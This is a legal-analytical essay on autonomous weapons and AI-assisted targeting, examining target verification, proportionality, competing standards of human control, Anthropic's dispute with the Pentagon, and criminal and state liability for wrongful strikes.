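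The ICRC's fourth step also weakens Sari's claim that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. For example, civilian ships may have left an area of sea, giving a commander good grounds to believe that only an enemy warship could trigger the weapon during the next hour. The commander does not know which ship the weapon will hit, but has ruled out every unlawful target it could realistically find. On Sari's reading, verification is still incomplete because no person has picked out the specific ship. But the treaty requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target, and ruling out the unlawful ones in advance is at least a plausible way to meet that standard. This works only where someone can rule them out, which is why the ICRC insists on such strict limits.

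Sari has the stronger argument about the ICRC's first step. A weapon that senses an emission and compares it with a library is gathering information and assessing its reliability. Both are parts of the legal duty, so the ICRC cannot reserve "the legal assessment" for people without specifying which part it means. Its paper begins to do this by accepting that machines may carry out technical tasks but requiring people to judge whether those processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. Sari's test is similar. He considers whether a reasonable commander would accept the level of certainty at which the weapon attacks, and a commander presumably has to decide that before launch.

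Sari and the ICRC still disagree about how far a match by the weapon counts towards verification. Sari argues that a match by a sufficiently reliable weapon can complete the verification of a particular object, because Article 57 specifies who bears the duty but not what instruments they must use. He accepts that, other things being equal, people must check for themselves where this is feasible and would give greater certainty. If waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, however, he would allow a capable weapon to perform all four components of verification. The ICRC denies that a technical feature can satisfy the duty of precaution by itself. It adds that an attacker may not use a weapon's speed as an excuse. If another weapon would have left time for a person to intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

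### Proportionality when nobody knows the target

If Sari is right about timing, people cannot finish assessing proportionality before launch either, because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage depend on the particular target, its location and its surroundings. Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has chosen a target. The same is true of the duty to prefer, among comparable targets, the one that endangers civilians least. A weapon that ranks five guns by distance lacks the information to do that.

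The ICRC agrees that users of such weapons cannot assess harm and advantage in specific terms. It again answers that every possible strike must be lawful. Suppose one of five guns stands beside a house, and attacks on the five are expected to kill 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 civilians. If the weapon is equally likely to choose any of them, the average is two deaths. Two deaths might not be excessive for destroying a gun, while nine might be. If so, a pilot who relied on the average could launch the weapon, but a pilot who applied the ICRC's test could not, because one of the five possible strikes would be unlawful.

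The military advantage is also uncertain. Several states hold that attackers should measure it over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several loitering weapons sent against the radars of one air-defence system, as long as the attack has definite limits. If the strikes are unconnected, the attacker must weigh each one's advantage separately. A pilot who sends a single weapon after any one of a battery's five guns, outside a wider attack, can therefore count only the loss of one gun, not of the whole battery.

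Sari sees three ways to comply with the rule after launch:

- The weapon can send what it senses to a person, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack. It also needs a working radio link, which jamming may break. And if that person then has to approve the target, the weapon is no longer selecting it autonomously.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. There is near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and Sari accepts that current AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements involved.
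- Programmers can make the weapon abort when it detects civilians or civilian property near the target. This demands less of the software but severely limits the weapon's usefulness, because an enemy can protect a gun by parking it beside a house. Sari adds that avoiding all damage to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding people.

The third option is the most realistic for now, but it works only if the software can detect civilians. A target profile for guns does not cover civilians, so programmers would have to add a separate detector and test how often it misses people. The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether has a similar effect, except that a commander applies the restriction before launch. It also has a similar drawback, since it would rule out much of the fighting in and around towns.

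### Verifying a nomination

In the reverse case, software nominates a vehicle and an officer approves the strike. The officer knows which object to verify, so the timing problem does not arise, but the officer may not be able to verify the target using only the output of the system that nominated it. The ICRC's paper does not cover such software.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common assumption that decision-support systems raise fewer legal problems than autonomous weapons because a person can correct their errors. Drawing on reports about the Israeli military's systems since October 2023, they argue that such software increasingly helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that it could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Israel contests some of those reports.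 Even if Israel is right, part of their argument holds, because a person can correct an error only with evidence that reveals it.

A nomination gives the officer some information and a suggested legal conclusion, for example that the vehicle is a self-propelled gun. It does little to help the officer assess how reliable that information is, since a score of 0.78 is no evidence that the system's scores are accurate. It may not help the officer pick out the right vehicle either, if the picture is an hour old and the vehicle could have moved. The American military manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information as the first feasible precaution. The Danish manual requires several types of information, preferably independent of each other. An officer who could watch live video but reads only the nomination has therefore not done everything feasible.

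Officers have long relied on reports they cannot check. If a scout radios that there is a gun at a crossroads and no other source is available, a commander may sometimes fire on that report alone. There is no obvious reason in principle to treat software differently, but the commander usually knows something about the scout's record and can ask what the scout saw. An officer relying on software alone would need to know how often it is right in similar terrain and weather. The earliest Maven models reportedly did badly in new terrain, so good test results from elsewhere would be a poor guide.

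Some systems cross-check their own data. Israel's Gospel reportedly confirms that a suspect's telephone is at a particular address before it raises an alert, according to work that Sari cites. The number and the location may come from separate feeds, but both concern the telephone. The feeds will still agree if the suspect has given the phone to a cousin, so the officer needs other evidence of who is in the building.

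Software also supplies figures for the proportionality assessment. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that commanders may come to treat this assessment as a calculation. She gives the example of the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit on the number of civilian deaths expected from a strike. Suppose the limit is five and the software estimates three deaths. The strike is within the limit, but the limit takes no account of the military advantage, and the law requires the commander to decide whether three deaths would be excessive in relation to that advantage. They might not be if the target is a gun that is shelling a town, but they probably would be if the gun's barrel is broken and it is waiting for repair.

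Dorsey traces this reliance on numbers to methods older than AI, such as estimates of collateral damage and calculations of blast radius, and argues that faster software will entrench it. This is plausible, though she does not measure the effect. She also accepts that these systems can help to protect civilians. A commander needs some estimate of how many people are near a target, but it is less useful as a check if it comes from the same images as the nomination, because a family hidden from the cameras will be missing from both.

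### The pilot's eight vehicles

The five guns in the pilot's area are easy to classify legally, even before launch, because a self-propelled gun is a military objective by nature. The weapon will pick out the individual guns. The pilot still has to find out what is in the area and how well the weapon can tell the vehicles there apart.

Suppose the weapon recognises every gun, and the two lorries and the ambulance each have the same independent chance of matching the profile by mistake. The weapon then picks at random among the matches. The table gives the chance that it hits a lorry or the ambulance.

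| Chance that each other vehicle matches by mistake | All five guns still there | All five guns gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 9 per cent | 49 per cent |

If the guns leave, the risk to the people in the other vehicles rises five- or sixfold, even though the weapon is just as accurate. Verification therefore depends partly on how old the pilot's information is. A pilot who saw the guns two minutes ago has done much more to protect the ambulance than one who relies on yesterday's satellite picture, even if both launch the same weapon with the same settings.

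In almost the same example, the ICRC says it would treat an attack as indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if someone activated such a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. With a mistake rate of 20 per cent, the pilot's attack would very probably be unlawful. With a rate of 1 per cent it might not be, because the presence of civilian vehicles alone does not make an attack indiscriminate under this test. The new treaty that the ICRC wants would forbid the launch in either case, because civilians are present. A pilot who does not know the rate cannot apply the test, and the ICRC also regards launching without knowing what else could trigger the weapon as indiscriminate.

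Sari would also accept the launch only if the weapon could verify its target well enough and the pilot could not feasibly do better. A pilot with live video and a weapon that can lock on to one vehicle can usually do better by choosing a gun that stands alone and locking the weapon on to it. The pilot, rather than the weapon, then selects the specific target and can weigh the harm to anyone nearby, which makes the dispute about timing irrelevant. The dispute still matters when the pilot cannot see the vehicles, for instance because jamming has cut the video. If the lorries and the ambulance may still be there, the pilot then needs good evidence that the weapon will not attack them, and a way to keep it from attacking a gun with a driver beside it.

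## What human control requires

The duty to verify a target applies to particular attacks, while standards of human control apply earlier, when an armed force designs and organises its attacks. These standards specify what must be left to a person. When Ekelhof wrote in 2018, most states agreed that autonomous weapons need some human control, but they disagreed on what control means and whether it should cover the weapon, some of its functions or each attack.

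Two invented cases show how the standards differ. In the first, an officer is in the loop for every attack, but receives 40 nominations an hour, each a dot on a map with a score, and approves every strike within ten seconds. In the second, a commander sends three loitering munitions into a wood two kilometres across, where drones have seen only military vehicles since dawn. The weapons may attack self-propelled guns there for 30 minutes, after which any weapon that has found none disarms itself. The commander knows how the weapons performed in tests but approves no individual strike, and so is not in the loop for any attack.

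### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. It also distinguishes this judgement from manual control of a weapon. On this view, people exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not approve each target.

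The 2023 version of the directive adds more specific requirements. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Anyone who authorises or operates it must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

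The pilot in the running example would therefore need a weapon that stays within the assigned area, and a reason to think it can tell guns from ambulances there. The commander with the wood meets the standard fairly easily. The hurried officer's case is harder to assess because the main requirement concerns what the design allows. A console with a "refuse" button and a link to live video allows judgement even if nobody opens the video. The duty of care gives a superior some grounds to object to ten-second approvals, but the directive sets no minimum time and does not list what an officer must look at.

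### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 and demanded such control over every individual attack. It used "meaningful" to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a computer gives the signal, knowing nothing else about the situation. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what control requires: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without this kind of control.

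The hurried officer fails this test and is almost exactly the person the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude. An officer with the same target nominations could pass if they had live video and the time to watch it.

Whether the commander meets the standard depends on how much counts as one attack. If each dive by a munition is a separate attack, nobody exercised judgement about any of them at the time. If the half-hour in the wood is one attack, the commander had good information about it and set its limits. But the standard becomes easier to meet as more is counted as one attack. A commander who treated a month of strikes across a province as one attack could claim control over the destruction of vehicles that had not been built when the month began.

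A more practical limit is how long the commander's information stays true. An ambulance travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 30 minutes, so drones that watch only the wood cannot rule out its arrival before the weapons disarm. If the weapons searched for five minutes, only an ambulance already within about 3.3 kilometres could arrive in time, and drones might be able to watch that much of the road. A fixed maximum area or time alone would not ensure that nothing could enter the area unseen while the weapons are active.

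Critics say "meaningful human control" is vague. Supporters can answer that "feasible" is vague too and that lawyers work with it every day. This is only partly convincing, because military manuals and court judgments have given "feasible" some content over decades, while no court has had to apply "meaningful human control" to a weapon. The more substantial objection, made by the United States, is that closer control over a weapon does not always give people more control over who gets hurt, which is the main reason to want it. A pilot who releases an unguided bomb by hand controls the release closely but may miss by 100 metres, whereas a homing weapon under looser control may do what the pilot intended much more reliably.

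### The UN formula

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons settled for a time on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called this "needed" for compliance with international law and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
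- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The commander's plan for the wood meets almost every requirement on this list. The pilot's attack might not, because a pilot who does not know the weapon's error rate cannot adequately anticipate its effects, even if the perimeter is well defined.

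The draft covers only systems that attack without human intervention, so its list of measures does not apply to the hurried officer, who has ten seconds to assess a dot on a map. If it did, the officer would have trouble meeting the first measure, because ten seconds is hardly enough for a legal assessment. The draft also told states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but only in the autonomous weapons it covers, even though this bias is the officer's most obvious weakness.

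"Needed" and "should" are also mild words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks for civil society, records that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow for such control, but the group did not adopt that proposal. Even the existing text was in dispute when the group met for its last week, on 31 August. The ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures, which it valued as practical guidance, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked them to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". By Friday, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, delegates were referring to "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applied to "control".

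How states interpret the text matters more than the change in word order. Turkey stated for the record that these references create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised. According to another United Nations transcript, Russia told a meeting the following week that human control is important but that each state should decide its form and method. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. If Russia's view prevails, two states could both claim to meet the standard while requiring quite different things of their pilots.

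A less noticed change affected what people must know about the weapon. The December draft called for commanders and operators to understand its capabilities and limitations. On 3 September the chair, In den Bosch, presented a softer version, under which the text would ensure that the weapon "can be understood". He explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure, according to the session transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The revision is realistic, because no state can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon. It is also easier to satisfy, because a weapon with a clear manual can be understood even if nobody has read the manual.

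### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what makes control meaningful. They began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In one of its examples, a learner steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go left, the instructor would have forced the car right, so she could not have changed the outcome. She still guides the car, because it turns right through her own steering and for her own reasons. On this theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the behaviour comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

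Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control over a whole arrangement of people, software and machines. The first, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

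Testers can check for tracking by changing a single fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the outcome changes. They could paint a red cross on a vehicle, stand a dummy driver beside a gun, or have the gun's crew raise a white flag. If the attack would still go ahead in every case, the arrangement does not track those reasons, even if a person launches the attack.

The hurried officer sees the same dot in all three tests and would approve all three strikes, so the officer's review adds nothing to what the software already tracks. The officer does not satisfy the tracing condition either, but a planner at headquarters who knows the software's error rate, and knows that reviewers have ten seconds for each nomination, understands the arrangement well enough to satisfy it. The arrangement still fails because it does not track the reasons for sparing an ambulance.

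The commander satisfies tracing by knowing the test results and accepting responsibility for the launch. Tracking is harder to satisfy because the weapons respond to hull length and turret shape, but not to a driver standing nearby. The limits the commander sets partly make up for this, because a weapon needs to respond to fewer reasons where fewer can arise. If no civilian can get into the wood within the half-hour, the weapon's inability to detect civilians does no harm.

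Limits on where and when a weapon operates cannot deal with every reason not to attack, because soldiers can surrender anywhere, including in a closely watched wood. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on the wounded or the surrendering. It wants to ban any target profile that represents a person. That would help an infantryman with his hands up, but not a gun crew who surrender while still in their vehicle.

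The conditions do not specify which reasons count when they conflict. A weapon that destroys a gun beside a civilian driver may track the commander's order but not the rule of proportionality. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later placed reasons on a scale, from a user's immediate intentions to more distant plans and values. The scale makes such conflicts clearer but does not determine which reason should prevail. In targeting, the law sets a minimum standard, so an acceptable arrangement must at least respond to the facts that would make an attack unlawful.

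| Standard | Officer who approves every strike in seconds | Commander who sets tight limits and approves no strike |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Unclear: the design may allow judgement that the officer does not use | Passes if tests support the plan |
| "Meaningful human control" | Fails for lack of information and time | Passes if the half-hour counts as one attack |
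| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Outside its scope; would probably fail the legal assessment | Passes on most measures |
| Tracking | Fails wherever the software fails | Passes only for reasons that the weapon can detect or the limits keep out |
| Tracing | The officer fails, but a planner may pass | Passes |

The hurried officer does not clearly meet any of the standards, despite being the only person in either case who approves each strike. The commander does better, but that depends heavily on facts about the wood. In a town, the same limits of two kilometres and 30 minutes would exclude very little.

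### Control across the targeting cycle

The commander does reasonably well because people can exercise control before anyone fires a weapon, which is Ekelhof's central point. She argues that target selection, a "critical function", runs through several phases of the targeting cycle and so need not be directly connected with the use of a weapon. Limits on collateral damage are passed down the chain with each target, and the objective stays under central control even when other units carry out the attack. She concludes that people exercise control throughout the process, and that autonomous technology may weaken that control but might also strengthen it by giving people a better picture of the battlefield.

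Ekelhof's description suggests that this kind of control is weakest once a force has run out of prepared targets. This may happen within days or weeks of the start of a war, because analysing an enemy's systems, such as its air defences, can take many months. States should start in peacetime, but studying the targets of a country with which they are not in conflict is politically sensitive. A force without prepared targets may spend its time reacting to events. Ekelhof quotes a warning in American air force doctrine that attacks can then become "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". The early phases contribute least to control in this period, when the approving officer is also likely to be busiest.

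She also leaves self-defence out of her analysis, because a crew under attack does not go through an elaborate targeting process. Her argument is therefore little reassurance about cases like the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. In such cases, much of the available control comes from the system's settings and the crew's training.

A more general reply to her argument is that many people can share control without any of them having an adequate view of the attack. Suppose an engineer knows that the recognition software sometimes mistakes a crane lorry for a gun. A liaison officer knows that a crane lorry is repairing the roof of a clinic today. An analyst knows that guns were in the next field at dawn, and the approving officer knows that a strike is due in five minutes. Each of them has done their job, and anyone who had all four pieces of information would stop the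 strike, but nobody does, so the lorry is hit.

Armed forces know about this problem, and targeting boards exist partly to bring lawyers, intelligence staff and commanders into one room. The boards may work well for a building that stays on a list for three weeks, but they help much less when software finds the target an hour after the meeting. The tracing condition is useful here because it replaces a general claim about shared control with a search for one person who could have understood both how the software fails and what was near the target. If there was no such person, the control shared among many people was not enough. An armed force could reduce the danger by sending the software's known errors and the latest reports about civilians to the same officer, and by giving that officer time to read them.

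### The rules after November 2026

No treaty yet imposes any of these standards. The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the expert group two more years. According to A News, the group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

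The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference used "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

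The expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so one determined state can block a text and majority support counts for less than in the General Assembly. Any standard that emerges is therefore likely to be acceptable to the United States, Russia and Turkey, which probably means it will be flexible. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

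The talks also concern weapons, so software that only advises falls largely outside them. A new protocol might include rules for the pilot on limiting an autonomous weapon's area and search time, but none for the officer who approves 40 nominations an hour. Some participants have noticed this gap, and a side event that UNODA listed for the final session dealt with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" and the retreat from the word "meaningful". A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding. The officer's firmest obligations are the existing duties to verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians.

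### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon used in its Maven targeting system, refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or to support mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and did not rule out fully autonomous ones in the future.

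The Pentagon answered that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not set military policy. When Anthropic held to its position, the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons, in many cases after a review by senior officials, so "any lawful purpose" would include some of what Anthropic had refused.

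The Pentagon's position has some merit, since elected governments answer for how their armed forces fight, and a company's terms of use are a strange place to settle the laws of war. But Anthropic was declining to supply a product for a use in which it expected the product to fail, as a maker of aircraft parts might, and did not claim to be settling those laws. Its argument is strongest on reliability, where the company knows more than its customer, and would be much weaker if the models became reliable enough.

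In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues that the line is in the wrong place because it makes the mere presence of an authorising human look like the main safeguard. A model that ranks targets for a hurried officer stays on the permitted side because a person approves every strike. Villar separates control, which includes the power to intervene in time, from judgement, which means assessing the particular circumstances under the law. The hurried officer has control in this sense but exercises almost no judgement.

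A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection from attack only while doing so. Whether he may be attacked depends on what he is doing at that moment, so the features he shares with known fighters do not settle the question. The officer who receives his name as a finished target may never learn what he was doing.

The objection is right about the hurried officer, but Villar goes too far in saying that systems which generate targets prevent people from making the legal assessment. An officer who receives a nomination can still open live video, ask for another source or refuse to strike. Having only ten seconds, or no video to open, is what prevents the assessment. Villar accepts that people can still exercise judgement when a system only presents the information it has gathered. A system that nominates a vehicle but also shows the officer the original images and the features that did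 and did not match falls between these two kinds of system. Whether the officer can judge its nominations depends on how much time the commander allows for each.

Anthropic's restriction would keep its model out of a fully autonomous version of the pilot's weapon, but it does not affect the officer's ten-second review. To change that review, a supplier or a government would have to set conditions on it, such as access to the original evidence, a limit on nominations per hour and a record of what the officer opened before approving. A supplier may have no way to check these conditions on a classified network, but the armed force could check them easily because the officer's console can log every click.

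## Legal liability when a joint decision goes wrong

Suppose the strike in the running example kills the ambulance's crew and patient, either because the pilot's autonomous weapon selected the ambulance or because an officer approved it as a target after the software nominated it. Prosecutors might consider charging the pilot, the officer, their commander or the developers. The families might seek compensation from the state or from the company that wrote the software. Different rules apply to each defendant, and most depend on what the defendant knew.

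Failing to verify the target is not in itself a war crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has no offence of neglecting precautions. An officer who approves a strike without watching the video may break the law of armed conflict, and the officer's state is responsible for that breach, but a prosecutor must prove more than this to convict the officer of a war crime.

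### The pilot and the officer

The Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, civilian objects, or medical vehicles that display a protective emblem such as the red cross. The last offence fits the ambulance best, because it applies even if the ambulance belongs to the enemy army.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge for all the Statute's crimes, unless another provision sets a different mental element. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

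The pilot meant to launch the weapon and destroy a gun, so Article 30 is satisfied only if the pilot knew that the weapon would hit the ambulance. The officer believed that the vehicle was a gun. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the mental element, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

| State of mind | The officer who approves the strike | Does Article 30 cover it? |
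|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recognises the ambulance and wants to hit it | Yes |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that it is an ambulance, and approves anyway | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a substantial risk that it is an ambulance, and approves without looking | Disputed, but probably not |
| Negligence | Believes it is a gun, though a careful officer would have opened the video | No |

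The pilot may have another defence, based on a doubt raised by Paola Gaeta that Marta Bo cites in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). If an autonomous weapon fails and hits something its user never chose, it is unclear whether the law should treat that attack as the user's act. The officer could not make this argument, because the crew fired at exactly the coordinates the officer approved.

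Bo also expects more prosecutions to concern omissions, since people will increasingly supervise machines instead of attacking directly. A pilot who watches the weapon dive towards a red cross and does not press "abort" knows all the relevant facts. But the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions outside command responsibility, so a court would have to treat the launch and the failure to abort as one course of conduct.

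### Whether recklessness is enough

A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Recklessness describes many of the worst plausible uses of targeting software better than intent does, so it matters a great deal whether recklessness is enough for liability.

ICC judges have mostly moved away from treating awareness of a risk as enough to establish intent. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga accepted that such awareness could be enough if the accused had reconciled himself to the result. Another chamber rejected that reading in 2009, and in 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case said the accused must foresee the result as virtually certain. The standard may be stricter still for attacks on civilians. Bo cites a 2008 decision in the Katanga case for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct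 intent.

Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to verify, makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003, trial judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. An officer who recklessly attacked civilians could therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the other treaty.

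The argument for including recklessness is that a person who knowingly gambles with other people's lives has done something wrong even without wanting them to die. Including it would also give officers a reason to open the video. The argument against it is that almost every attack near civilians carries a known risk, and the law permits attacks that are expected to kill some of them if the harm is not excessive. A recklessness offence would depend heavily on the word "unjustified", and judges would apply that word years later, knowing how the attack ended.

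A large batch of nominations blurs the line between risk and certainty. In the earlier example, software listed 20 vehicles, six of which were not guns. Suppose that those six are all civilian lorries and that an officer who knows the error rate approves the whole list. The officer foresees a 30 per cent chance of error for each vehicle, but is practically certain that some civilians will be hit. If the 20 approvals form one attack, that looks like awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events, whereas the officer is at most reckless 20 times if each approval is a separate attack. A court would probably take each strike separately, because the offence concerns the object of an attack, but the result then depends on how the prosecutor counts the attacks.

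### Knowledge in separate places

Even a recklessness standard would often leave nobody liable. In the pilot's case, suppose a test engineer knows that the weapon wrongly accepts one lorry or ambulance in five. With eight vehicles in the area, the chance of hitting one of the three protected vehicles is then about 9 per cent. But the engineer does not know that anyone will launch the weapon near an ambulance. The pilot knows that an ambulance is present but has seen only a summary that gives an error rate of 1 per cent, which implies a risk of about 0.5 per cent.

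A 9 per cent risk might be substantial enough for recklessness, but nobody was aware of it. A criminal court cannot convict the pilot or the engineer by combining what each of them knew, or by adding what the software had stored. If the program gave the ambulance a low score but the officer's screen showed only the word "gun", the score is evidence of what the officer could have learned, not of what the officer knew.

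If the officer suspected the truth and left the video unopened to avoid confirming it, many national courts would treat that as knowledge, though it is less certain that the ICC would. A prosecutor would also need evidence of that motive, since an officer with 40 nominations an hour has an innocent reason for not opening videos.

This pattern is older than targeting software. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in ordinary airstrikes. The person estimating casualties feels pressure from the commander to give a low figure, the commander relies on information that looks good, and afterwards everyone blames a flaw in someone else's work. Bo worries that software adds more people to this chain, such as those who label the training data, and more places where errors can enter.

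### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute may offer a lower threshold. It makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if (1) the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, (2) the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated, and (3) the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control over those forces.

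This rule applies only when subordinates have committed crimes, even though its "should have known" standard is close to negligence. A commander who allowed ten-second approvals is therefore not liable under it if the officer made an honest mistake, because there was no crime to prevent. The weapon cannot take the officer's place as the subordinate, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. Alessandra Spadaro made that point in the title of an article that Bo cites, "A Weapon is No Subordinate".

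Command responsibility therefore helps least where knowledge is divided. It could help if recklessness were enough to make the officer liable. A commander who saw from the console logs that officers were approving strikes they suspected were wrong, and did nothing, would then fall within Article 28.

A commander who orders the launch after reading both the engineer's test report and a message that the area is full of ambulances can also be directly guilty. Sending both kinds of report to one person would make accidents less likely, as the previous section suggested, but it would also make prosecution easier, which gives a cautious commander a perverse reason not to want them.

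### Heller and Bo on accountability gaps

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to too high a standard. In the 2023 article to which Bo was replying, Heller pointed out that human warfare has the same gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no war crime if it turns out to be something else, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because machines will identify targets more accurately.

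Heller is right about the law. If the pilot had flown over the field, mistaken the ambulance for a gun and bombed it without a machine's help, the mistake of fact would protect the pilot just as well.

Bo accepts that the gap exists in human warfare but denies that it is inevitable. Part of it comes from how states have written the law and from a lack of political will to prosecute, and states can change both. She also rejects the comparison between humans and machines. Armed forces rarely use an autonomous weapon in isolation, and an error often begins with a person's choice of training data, passes through software and ends with another person's approval. Nobody can sort such errors neatly into human and machine ones. There are also few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so Heller's prediction of fewer mistakes has no reliable baseline.

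Even if someone could show that a machine is more accurate than people, using it could still increase the number of wrong attacks for which nobody is criminally liable. Suppose people wrongly hit protected vehicles in two out of 100 attacks and a machine does so in one. If the machine allows an army to carry out 300 attacks in the time it previously took to carry out 100, the number of such wrong attacks rises from two to three.

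The more important difference is what the organisation knew. Heller's malfunctioning missile is an accident because no one had reason to expect that failure, whereas a 20 per cent error rate in a test report is one that somebody has already measured. A pilot who never receives the report makes as innocent a mistake as the soldier who saw a tank, but the institution's failure is not innocent. Heller's comparison therefore works for individual guilt but much less well for the arrangement as a whole.

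Bo offers no finished alternative, but she expects courts to rely more on what people could foresee and less on direct intent. She notes that no one has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting system. She also worries that courts applying a standard based on risk would convict the wrong person. In aviation, investigators and the public kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Under a recklessness offence, courts could similarly convict the officer who had ten seconds to decide instead of whoever set the quota.

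### The state

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as reflecting customary law, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles set no general requirement of intent or fault. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

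This avoids much of the problem of divided knowledge. The pilot, a military test engineer and the commander all act for the state. If the state could feasibly have sent the test report to the pilot, it failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, even if each person did an assigned job properly. (A contractor's engineer is harder to count in this way, but the army could still have demanded the test results.)

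The state is still liable only if it breached a rule. If the army tested the weapon thoroughly, told the pilot the true error rate and watched the area, and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no breach. The families would then have no right to compensation, even though the ambulance crew had done nothing wrong. Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo cites, has proposed a system of "war torts" to make states pay for civilian harm more generally, but states have not adopted one.

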